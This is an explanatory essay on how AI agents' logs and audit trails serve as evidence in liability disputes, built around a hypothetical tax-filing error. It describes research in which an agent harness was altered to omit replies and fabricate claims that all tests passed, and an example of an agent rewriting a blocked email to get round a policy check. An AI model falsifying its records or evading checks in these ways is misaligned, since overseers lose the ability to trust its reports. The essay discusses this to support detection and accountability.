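# Audit trails of AI agents as evidence in professional liability and contract disputes

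## The records an agent leaves and the questions a dispute asks of them

An audit trail is a set of records kept so that someone who was not there can later reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. Accountants and banks kept them on paper long before computers. The trails matter most after something has gone wrong, when a client, an auditor or a court wants to know whose mistake it was. Professionals now hand some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, files or a payment service. An agent can finish in minutes a job that several people used to handle and initial in turn.

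Suppose an American accountant tells an AI agent to prepare and file the tax return of a client, a florist who runs her shop as a sole proprietor. The agent reads her ledger, fills in the return and submits it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The ledger includes a $30,000 deposit, which was a loan from the florist's brother. The return counts it as sales, so she pays tax on money she has to repay. A year later, a new accountant notices the error.

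### Six questions

Who decided that the loan was income? Nobody can answer that as it stands. Perhaps the florist had typed "sales" next to the deposit. Perhaps the accountant's instructions were to treat every deposit as sales, or the agent received only part of the ledger, or it had everything it needed and got the entry wrong. The question becomes manageable once it splits into six, because different records bear on each:

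1. Who set the task? The florist engaged the accountant, probably by a signed letter, and the accountant typed an instruction to the agent.
2. Who granted the permission? A grant is a permission that a system other than the agent issues before an action, and it names what the agent may do. Permission to read a ledger does not include permission to file a return.
3. What was the agent shown? The ledger may have changed since, and a note about the loan on page 40 is no use if the software passed on 30 pages.
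4. What did the agent do? It entered certain figures on certain lines and sent a particular version of the return.
5. Who reviewed it? An approval is a recorded act by which a person accepts a proposed action or a finished result. The accountant may have given one, and so may the florist.
6. What effect followed? The IRS accepted the return, and money left the florist's account.

US tax practice already produces a paper record of what a client approved. Before a firm enters a client's PIN as the signature on an electronically filed individual return, the client signs Form 8879. In the draft December 2026 revision, the client declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete. The form also repeats up to five figures from the return, including total tax. The firm must have the signed form before it transmits the return, and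 afterwards it links the form to the submission's 20-digit number. An outsider can therefore match each authorisation to one filing, and could detect a change to the total tax made between signing and filing. The authorisation does not cover later filings. The IRS's *Clarification regarding Form 8879 (Rev. January 2021)*, which the agency now labels historical, required a separate signed form for each return. A standing permission for an agent to "file returns" is much less specific, because it is not tied to a particular return.

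However, the form doesn't show whether the accountant, a junior or an agent put the loan under sales. The firm is instructed to write its own name on the authorisation line, not the name of the individual who prepared the return.

### What the software records

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and usually writes the agent's log. A tool call is a request by the agent to another program, together with its arguments, such as a request to the bookkeeping program for the year's entries or a request to the filing program with the return attached. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that accountability depends heavily on the harness, because the model proposes an action while the harness manages the credentials and determines the conditions under which the action takes effect.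 If the agent could file the florist's return without a click from the accountant, somebody had set up the harness to allow it.

A trace is the linked record of all the steps in one run of an agent. A good trace shows much of what the agent received and did. It may show little about whether the agent had permission, since, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a trace can hold every tool call and still lack the version of the policy that allowed them. It also ends when the run ends, while a tax bill can arrive months later. The audit trail therefore has to include more than the trace. In the florist's case it would include the engagement letter, the grant, any approval, Form 8879 and the acknowledgement from the IRS. That acknowledgement is an independent record because it comes from a system outside the control of the agent and its harness.

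There is some evidence that designers have thought more about recording agents' actions than about checking them. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which controls were clear to a reader. Monitoring traces were clear in 37 documents, the points at which a person or a policy could stop the agent in 6, and the independence of whoever or whatever checked the result in 4. They chose the documents for their detail rather than at random, and firms may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how many agents run without review.

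Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility for logging between an agent's developers and the organisation that deploys it. Their report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. They recommend that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. The deploying organisation should fit the logging to its own work and protect the logs, including by making them tamper-evident so that later changes can be detected. The list of what developers should capture does not include human approvals, and human oversight is a separate principle in the report.

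In the example, the accountant's firm is the operator, the party that deploys the agent. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent service, and it may hold the logs on its own servers. A three-person accounting practice will probably keep the product's default settings.

### What the florist would have to prove

If the florist sues, she will most likely claim professional negligence, and perhaps breach of the engagement letter as well. In *Wise v. DLA Piper* (2013), a California appeal court quoted an older case for the four elements of negligence, all of which the claimant has to prove: a duty to use the "skill, prudence, and diligence" that members of the profession commonly have, a breach of that duty, a proximate causal connection between the conduct and the injury, and actual loss.

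Duty depends mostly on who set the task and what people wrote before the agent ran. Journal of Accountancy's *Falling hurts; so does litigation* explains that a signed engagement letter can establish the duty, and so can conduct, if the parties behaved as accountant and client without signing anything. The standard of care is harder to define. The column illustrates it with a hundred auditors answering the same question. Their answers differ but cluster, and the cluster is roughly the standard.

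In June 2026, the IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners told them that they remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI and must verify its facts and calculations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. A departure from professional standards often suggests a breach in a civil case, though it does not automatically amount to one.

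The agent's records first become relevant on the question of breach. They can help show whether the accountant let the agent file without a check, whether he compared the return with the ledger, and whether the loan agreement was in the folder that the agent read. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) gives similar examples of how a professional might be negligent with AI, including unsuitable tools, poor testing and a failure to supervise or verify outputs. If the accountant checked the return carefully but wrote nothing down, he has only his memory to offer as evidence. For that reason, Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, has urged lawyers and judges to check AI output and to be able to "demonstrate by a clear audit trail" that they did so, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft reports.

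Causation depends on whether the loss would have happened anyway. Suppose the accountant never looked at the return. If the ledger entry was labelled "sales" and nothing else in the file indicated a loan, a careful reviewer might have missed the error too, and the claim could fail despite the clear breach. If the agent was given the loan agreement and ignored it, a reviewer with the same file would probably have caught the mistake. Only a record of what the agent was shown, in the version it was shown, can distinguish the two cases.

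Almost all the evidence of loss comes from outside the agent, in tax account records, bank statements and the new accountant's invoice. If the florist can still amend the return and get her money back, her loss may be only the cost of the correction.

A client can win a professional liability case without any of the agent's records. King & Spalding's *New York Court Grants Summary Judgment to Tax Client on Accounting Malpractice* (2023) describes a dispute that involved no AI. The accounting firm Lutz & Carr advised a television production company, NFGTV, to switch from cash to accrual accounting, which counts income when it is earned rather than when it is received. According to the company, the firm then failed to prepare the 2016 tax forms that the switch required, and the company and its owners overpaid $3.5 million in federal income tax. The firm applied to the IRS to make the change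 late, but the application failed. The court decided liability without a trial because it found no real dispute that the firm had departed from accepted standards and so damaged its clients. It also rejected the argument that later preparers, who had missed the error, had broken the chain of causation.

When the filing itself shows the error, as it does here, a client may have little need for a trace. The accountant may need it more if he wants to shift part of the cost to a client who mislabelled a deposit or to the company that sold him the agent.

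### Who answers for an agent

He cannot shift it to the AI agent, which is not an agent in the legal sense. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, with the consent of both and under the principal's control. Powell notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, describes computer programs as "mere instrumentalities" of the person who uses them.

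Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reach a compatible view through computer science. They argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software", so it makes little sense to manage them through the incentives and penalties that work on people. Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify what can go wrong, such as unclear authority or rogue actions, and then look for engineering remedies, especially in the interfaces through which programs accept requests from one another. One such remedy would be a filing service that refuses any return without an approval code from the accountant and leaves a record each time.

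Legislators and lawyers have mostly taken the same view. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose earlier legal statements courts have cited, concluded in July 2026 that AI has no legal personality. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee, but an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. So "the agent decided" is never a complete answer to any of the six questions, because each answer must identify a person or a firm.

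Agency law can still help determine which one. Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised the conduct, and suggests that a setting or permission toggle could be evidence that they did. Past practice could also be evidence. If the accountant had let the agent file forty returns without stepping in, a court might infer permission for the forty-first.

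United States law has not settled how responsibility divides among operator, provider and user. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a company that supplied screening software, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. That theory could make providers liable, but Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability in their contracts and require human oversight. An accountant who agreed to such a term and then let the AI agent file alone would have a weak claim against the provider. The approval log, or the lack of entries in it, would be the proof that no one had reviewed the filing.

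The American Law Institute, the body behind the Restatement, approved a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, and its advisers were still meeting over a draft in June 2026. The English statement is a little more definite. In Whittaker's summary, careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as are developers of narrowly targeted applications, while makers of general-purpose models mostly escape liability for uses they could not foresee. A tax-filing agent sold to accountants looks like a narrowly targeted application, so in London its developer might be a defendant alongside the florist's accountant.

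### When the records reach a court

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The florist's lawyer could ask for the agent's trace, the accountant's instructions and any approvals, including the parts that hurt the accountant's case.

The preservation duty begins earlier, once a lawsuit is reasonably expected, which might be the day her angry letter arrives. From then on, the accountant must stop deleting relevant material and switch off any automatic deletion. A federal court can impose remedies or penalties on a party that permanently loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them.

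A retention period is the time for which a law, contract or policy requires someone to keep a record, whether or not there is a dispute. The accountant must keep Form 8879 for three years from the return's due date or the day the IRS received the return, whichever is later. The form's instructions set no retention period for the agent's trace, which the software could delete much sooner if nobody has changed its default settings.

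Authentication means showing that a record is what the party offering it says it is. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a trace needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it came from the run in question. This usually requires someone who can explain which system wrote the file and how it got to the courtroom.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current proceedings that a party offers to prove what it asserts. US courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. One exception covers records that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from the information of someone who knew about it. The other side can still defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy. A court would probably admit a note in the accountant's file reading "checked against ledger, March 14" if the firm writes such a note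 for every return on the day of the check, but probably not if he wrote it after the florist complained.

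## What agent software logs today

If the accountant hands over the log of the run that produced the florist's return, the florist's lawyer will probably receive a long file of short entries, most of them about computing rather than tax. How many of the six questions the lawyer can answer from it depends on the format the harness uses and on settings that somebody chose, or never looked at, before the run.

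### How a trace fits together

Developers invented traces to find faults in software with many parts. Each step in a run produces a span, which is a record with a name, a start time and an end time. A span also carries an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier of its own and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. A viewing program uses these links to redraw the run as a tree. A simplified trace of the florist's return might look like this:

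| Span | Parent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The agent starts work on the return |
| 2 | 1 | The model receives the instructions and requests the ledger |
| 3 | 1 | The bookkeeping program supplies the ledger |
| 4 | 1 | The model receives the ledger and requests a filing |
| 5 | 1 | The filing tool runs |
| 6 | 5 | The filing tool sends the return to the IRS |

If the agent was preparing returns for two clients in the same minute, a reader would need the identifiers as well as the clock times to tell which ledger went with which filing. The identifiers don't explain why $30,000 was recorded under sales, so someone also has to read what the model received in span 4 and what it wrote in reply.

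The tree also includes only the steps recorded with its identifiers. The harness has to pass these identifiers to every program it calls, and an outside system such as the IRS's may not keep them. Someone would then have to use the submission number to match span 6 to the IRS acknowledgement.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for the data programs record, so that one company's monitoring tool can read another company's traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model and grades each field by how strongly the project expects software to record it. Only the type of operation and the name of the provider are always mandatory. A few more fields are mandatory when they apply or are available, including the model requested, an error code and an identifier for the conversation.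 The recommended fields include the model that answered, its settings, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Content is logged only if the operator opts in. It includes the messages sent to the model, the model's output, the system instructions (standing orders that the developer or operator supplies separately from the chat) and the definitions of the available tools. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Even when an operator turns on content logging, the software may filter or shorten the content.

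With these defaults, a trace of the florist's return would show that a model read something and answered, but it would not mention the loan. The defaults make sense for a developer who wants to know why a program is slow, and an accountant also has reasons not to copy client ledgers into a monitoring system.

The token counts could still help her. If the ledger is about 20,000 tokens long and span 4 records 12,000 input tokens, the model cannot have received the whole ledger in that call. That partly answers what the agent was shown. A count of 25,000 would prove much less, because some of those tokens might be instructions.

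A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, extends the scheme to agents that might email a colleague or complete a payment. The project's list of fields includes one for the arguments of a tool call, which could hold an email's recipient, but recording it is optional. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the conventions are designed for developers. The agent's name, identifier and version identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. Monitoring products also seem to be designed for developers. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation type for its timeline of agent activity, which are enough to group the steps of a run.

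The conventions are also unfinished and still had "Development" status in May 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the provider field, another added details of tool calls, and a third changed how tool steps are named. OpenTelemetry also said existing tools should keep their old version of the conventions as the default, so two products could label the same run differently. A witness who explains a trace to a court will need to know which version it follows.

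### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Some engineers have proposed log formats designed for auditors. Two are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. It creates no legal duty, and the requirements it marks "MUST" apply only to those who choose to implement it, although a contract could adopt its terms.

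*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a logging format. Sharif cites the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI as a reason to have one. Version 00, published in March, has eleven mandatory fields, and version 01, published in August, adds a twelfth.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id | A unique identifier for the record |
| timestamp | The time of the event |
| agent_id | The agent's identifier |
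| agent_version | The release of the agent's software |
| session_id | The run to which the record belongs |
| action_type | One of seven types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, or a lifecycle event such as a start or stop |
| action_detail | Details that depend on the type, such as the tool's name |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
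| parent_record_id | The identifier of the record immediately before |
| prev_hash | A hash of the record immediately before, which helps expose later edits |
| record_phase (version 01 only) | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action |

The "parent" here is simply the previous record, so a session forms a line, whereas an OpenTelemetry trace forms a tree.

No mandatory field records the person the agent is working for. The optional fields include the model, a risk score and a "human override", for a person who intervenes in or overrides an action. Sharif recommends using a pseudonym or a role in place of that person's name, so a litigant would also need the firm's key to the pseudonyms. There is no separate field for a reviewer who checks an action and lets it through unchanged.

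The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the records. For a tool call, the software stores a hash of the arguments, which is a short string computed from the data. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and the data can't be recovered from the hash. If the accountant kept a copy of the ledger in the same form as the input the software hashed, an expert could confirm that the agent read that version. If he kept only the hash, he can't show what the ledger contained. The draft allows firms to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the audit trail, so the format's usefulness in a dispute depends heavily on whether they do.

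The draft illustrates the difficulty with a payment agent that checks a sanctions list, approves a transfer of £500 and sends it within 1.2 seconds. The six records list the tools, the model and version 3.2 of a payment policy. The amount appears as a "cost estimate". The recipient's identity is recorded only inside a hash, and no person is listed in the records.

Version 01 mostly changed when records are written and who writes them. According to Sharif, independent implementers had pointed out that software could comply fully with version 00 and still produce no evidence that a policy check had ever stopped an action, because it could write every record afterwards. Version 01 therefore requires a record before execution whenever a decision ends in a refusal or a referral to a human. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that changes an outside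 system, moves money or delegates work.

These early records are easy to misread. In a record from before the action, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed, and the payment itself might still fail. The recording software also applies the phase label itself, so the label doesn't prove when the record was written. In Sharif's example, a record marked as written before the sanctions check gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which the software could not have known until the check ended. An outside timestamp would be better evidence, but it is optional.

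Version 01 lets an agent with a weakly verified identity write its own log. At level L2 and above, it recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, write and sign the records. It also adds standard codes for refusal reasons and an optional fingerprint of the full content, which a firm can keep after erasing the content.

Both versions recommend keeping records for at least six months, or twelve for high-risk systems. A firm that deleted its records at six months would have had none left when the florist's new accountant noticed the error.

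### AIMS and its seven minimum fields

The other proposal is further along in the IETF. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its six authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted the draft and, in September 2026, replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, known as AIMS after the identity management system it describes.

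AIMS builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens on which people allow one app to use their data in another. An authorisation server issues a grant, and the agent presents an access token to the service it wants to use. The audit rules in the July text require a tamper-evident log with at least seven items for each event. For the florist's return, they would be roughly:

- the agent's verified identifier (the tax agent);
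- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one (the accountant);
- the resource or tool (the filing service);
- the action requested and the authorisation decision (submit a return, allowed);
- the time, and an identifier that links the request to entries in other logs;
- any security assessment that influenced the decision, such as a check that nobody had altered the agent's software;
- any later withdrawal or restriction of access, with its cause.

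This list covers permission much better than OpenTelemetry's and names a person or system behind the agent, but it covers the content of actions poorly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined the September draft and found that the seven fields leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. The entries could be identical whether the agent treated the loan as sales or treated it correctly, and whether it emailed the finished return to the florist or to a stranger.

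Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which could carry some of these details. A transaction token is a short-lived credential for a single transaction, and it can include the amount so that nobody can reuse it for a larger payment. But for privacy, they recommend that services log a token's identifier or hash rather than the whole token. The amount could therefore limit the payment and still be missing from the log.

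The seven fields do not include prompts or model outputs either. AIMS leaves the retention period and the policy the agent is supposed to follow to each deployment. The July text does recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain of a task, including the resulting actions, which would require recording more than the minimum.

### Microsoft's audit log for Copilot

A small firm is more likely to have a log that came with its office software than one that follows either draft. One example is the log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the documentation for Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, each interaction with Copilot has an audit entry that records the user's account, the time, the application and references to the files Copilot accessed. The entry omits the text of the prompt and response, which Microsoft stores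 separately and administrators can search with Microsoft's discovery tools.

Microsoft keeps audit entries for 180 days under the standard licence and allows longer periods under premium licences. A firm with the standard licence would have lost the entries about the florist's ledger months before anyone noticed the error, unless it had exported them.

The log has also had gaps. In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot could sometimes give a user information from a file without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, told him it did not plan to notify customers. For the period before the fix, the lack of an entry is therefore poor evidence that Copilot did not access a file, but a firm unaware of the fault might in good faith present it to a court as reliable.

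### Which questions each format answers

The table takes each format on its own, without the contracts, emails and outside records that a firm might also hold.

| Question | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail, version 01 | AIMS minimum fields | Copilot audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | No; optional prompt text shows the words, not their author | No | Partly: the user or system behind the agent | Partly: the user's account |
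| Who granted the permission? | No | Partly: the decision, with an optional policy reference | Partly: the decision, but not always who approved it | No |
| What was the agent shown? | Only with optional content switched on | Only an optional hash | No | Partly: the files, with the gaps that Korman found |
| What did the agent do? | The steps; arguments are optional | The tool used and a hash of the arguments | The action and the tool, without the arguments | That an interaction took place, and in which application |
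| Who reviewed it? | No | Only referrals and interventions | No separate field | No |
| What effect followed? | Errors, and the tool's reply if recorded | An outcome code and a hash of the reply | No | No |

A firm could combine formats, for instance by using AIMS for permissions and OpenTelemetry, with content capture turned on, for the agent's work. It would need the same identifier in both logs to match the entries.

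### Whose account, and which agent

Even a detailed entry may name the wrong party. If the accountant lets the agent use his login to the filing service, the service will record his name, as if he had typed the figures himself. This may not matter to the florist, since the firm is probably liable to her either way. But if the accountant wants to blame the provider, the entry under his login is evidence that he filed the return himself.

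A shared service account makes it harder to tell who sent a message. In a teaching example from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message.

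Many programs identify themselves with a static API key, a long password that a program presents with each request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against such keys for agents, because a key works for anyone who holds it and doesn't show who that is. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article by one of the AIMS authors, compares an agent to "a privileged insider with no audit trail" when its credentials lack context or a firm link to its identity.

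The remedy in AIMS is to put two names in the access token, one for the agent and one for the user behind it. The filing service could then record "tax agent, for the accountant". *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies the idea to platforms that run many agents for each customer, and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If a platform reused identifiers, an entry from last year might seem to point to an agent that did not exist at the time. Even with both names, the token shows only that the agent had access on the accountant's behalf, which he may have agreed to months before the agent touched the florist's ledger.

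Delegation between agents adds another gap. Suppose the tax agent has a bookkeeping agent from another provider sort the deposits, and that agent classifies the loan as sales. In Sharif's format, the tax agent would log the other agent's identifier and a hash of the task description. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and the handover record must refer to the new session. The draft defines no field for that reference, so different products may put it in different places.

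AIMS has a different weakness because its minimum fields include only one for the user or system behind an agent, and the draft counts another agent as a system. When the bookkeeping agent opens the ledger, that field could name the accountant or the tax agent. If it names the accountant, the entry can omit the tax agent, and an investigator has to work out that agent's role by matching identifiers across logs. Zhao leaves responsibility across such chains of agents to future work.

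In the florist's case, the tax agent's trace might show only that the bookkeeping agent returned a sales total. The log that could show whether the bookkeeping agent received the loan agreement would probably be on another company's servers.

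## Testing whether a log can settle a claim about an agent

Suppose that company hands over its log a year later and says nobody has touched it. The florist's lawyer has to ask whether anyone changed an entry after the software wrote it (integrity) and whether the software recorded everything the agent did (completeness). Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about agents. Cryptography can help a lot to show that a log is tamper-proof, but very little to show that it is complete.

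### How a hash chain exposes a change

The usual protection against editing is a hash chain. The software computes a fingerprint (a hash) for each entry from two things, the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value.

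Real hash functions are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 16.

| Entry | Sum | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 says 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens client file 62 | 7 × 16 + 62 = 174 | 74 | 74 |
| 2. Agent receives 30 pages of the ledger | 7 × 74 + 30 = 548 | 48 | 58 |
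| 3. Agent files an 18-page return | 7 × 48 + 18 = 354 | 54 | 24 |

Suppose the note about the loan was on page 40, and the provider of the tax agent keeps this log. The provider would rather entry 2 showed 40 pages, because its software is probably at fault if the agent never received the note. If somebody there changes 30 to 40, anyone who redoes the sum gets 58, but the log still has 48. If they also change the 48 to 58, the fingerprint in entry 3 should be 24, but the log has 54. The editor therefore has to rewrite every fingerprint that follows the edit.

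The toy function is weak because 130 pages would also give 48. Many of these systems use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same number.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source library built around this kind of chain. The library logs a model's training and deployment, and people can add entries for approvals, waivers and formal statements, each with a named owner and a reason. In the florist's case, such a trail could show which version of the tax agent was running in March and who had approved its release. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, it would show the order of events but not that one event caused another.

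They also write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That seems too strong for a chain on its own, because if the provider deletes entry 3, the first two entries still verify.

### Why someone else has to hold a checkpoint

The provider can also change 30 to 40 and recompute the fingerprints as 74, 58 and 24. The new chain is consistent from end to end, and a computer can rebuild a long log in moments. Zhang (2026) concedes in *Right to History* that, in a system designed to keep agent records on a user's own machine, somebody with full control of the machine can stop the recorder, edit the storage and rebuild the whole structure.

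The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint that somebody else keeps. If the accountant had received an email on filing day giving the latest fingerprint as 54, a log ending in 24 would be plainly wrong. *Traceable World State* (2026), a paper on logs for robots, lists a trusted final fingerprint, a digital signature and a timestamp from a remote service as alternatives. A signature helps only if whoever keeps the log has no access to the signing key, because a provider that signs its own log can also sign a rebuilt one.

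A checkpoint also can't be used to detect edits made before the keeper sent it. If the keeper sends one every hour, the provider has up to an hour to alter new entries before a checkpoint covers them.

### An action that nobody wrote down

If the software may have failed to record an email, the log alone can't settle whether every email had permission. Zhao's argument compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In the other, it also sends email *c* without permission and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, with two entries, valid signatures, an unbroken chain, and a matching checkpoint. Anyone who reads only that log has to give the same answer in both cases, but "every email had permission" is true in the first and false in the second. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the missing email changes nothing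 that the cryptography covers.

Financial auditors test whether recorded events happened and, separately, whether the books contain every event that should be there. To check for omissions, they start from documents that the client did not write, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. An agent's log has no independent records to check it against unless someone arranges for them.

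Numbering messages can reveal some omissions from a log. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witness programs at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool, and each program numbers the messages that pass through it. If someone removes message 7, a reader sees 6 followed by 8. But an email that leaves by a route with no witness never gets a number, so no gap appears.

### The 28 falsified runs

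Zhao supports the argument with an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for writing code, then modified aider to write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

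Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy (a program through which all traffic had to pass) logged each request to the model and each reply, while the surrounding system logged which programs ran and which files changed. Scripts then compared the ledger with the record, counting material found only in the ledger as an omission and material found only in the record as a fabrication. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

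The hash chain's score of zero was expected, since a chain fingerprints whatever the harness writes, true or false. The ledger's perfect score also came from an easy test, with one harness, 28 short coding runs, and researchers who knew what was false. In a fairer later test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before doing 84 new runs on another company's model, then made 66 altered copies of the resulting records. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 originals.

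The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. The unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. In most of these cases, the model had asked for several tools at once or added an argument that the harness doesn't accept, and the harness rejected the call without recording the request or the rejection. Rejected calls have no outside effect, so their absence would rarely mislead anyone about what an agent did, but it could easily mislead someone about what the agent tried to do.

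People and AI models were much worse at finding alterations by reading the record alone. Twenty human readers, with three assigned to each record, identified 37% of altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of genuine ones. They were acquaintances of the researchers, not forensic experts, so a specialist might do better. The most accurate AI reader identified 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine ones. An expert witness who reads a log and finds it plausible has probably not established much about whether it is true.

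Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. All 16 were open source, and most were for coding, so products sold to accountants may differ.

### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao uses an invented case to show how independent records can settle a claim, or fail to. A firm's document agent summarises a folder and emails documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as stated, because it doesn't specify the period, the records or what counts as approval. Zhao requires four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, and a rule for deciding the claim.

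The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts approval in batches.

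Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, and the authorisation server writes the grant log. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes a delivery log and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show at least one violation. It is *supported* only if the records cover every email in the period and show that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

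Zhao applies these verdicts to five states of the evidence. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address and that somebody set up an approval step. It contains no emails, so the March claim is undecidable. The other four states each add an email:

| State and email | Agent log | Grant log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: tx-19 | Names a grant | Approval of the same recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | Delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching attachment | Met the policy |
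| C: tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | No grant, and the log is complete | Delivery to a press address | Violated the policy |
| D: tx-31 | No grant and no linking identifier | Lost for that hour in a storage migration | Delivery | Undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The evidence for email tx-19 is good because three separately written records agree. That evidence doesn't yet support the claim about March, because the auditor would have to match the records for every other delivery too.

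Email tx-23 is enough on its own to contradict the claim. A user apparently clicked to confirm it in the chat window, but P-7 requires a grant, and the grant log, which is complete, has none for this email. The firm's original sentence might still be true of the email in ordinary English, since a person did approve it in some sense. The verdict could therefore be "contradicted" even though the sentence a client relied on was true. None of the three records shows what the user understood when clicking.

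It would be wrong to report a violation for tx-31, because the grant is missing from the surviving records but may have existed. This case builds on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proves that if the relevant entries all lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an email, the agent rewrites it, and a person then approves it. If the log has only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was never blocked or was a second attempt to get round the policy.

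The fourth email came from the shared account described earlier. The agent's signed log doesn't include it and still passes verification. No grant matches the email, but that doesn't yet establish a violation by the agent, because none of the records shows who sent it.

One email, tx-23, contradicts the March claim, and a single well-documented exception is enough to disprove it. Even without tx-23, the other records would not have supported the claim, because proving it requires a record that would have shown any exception. The formal proofs assume that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents them. That assumption calls for some caution, since the aider experiment shows how easily a harness can invent entries. It matters less for tx-23 because the gateway also recorded the delivery and the firm had little reason to invent a violation.

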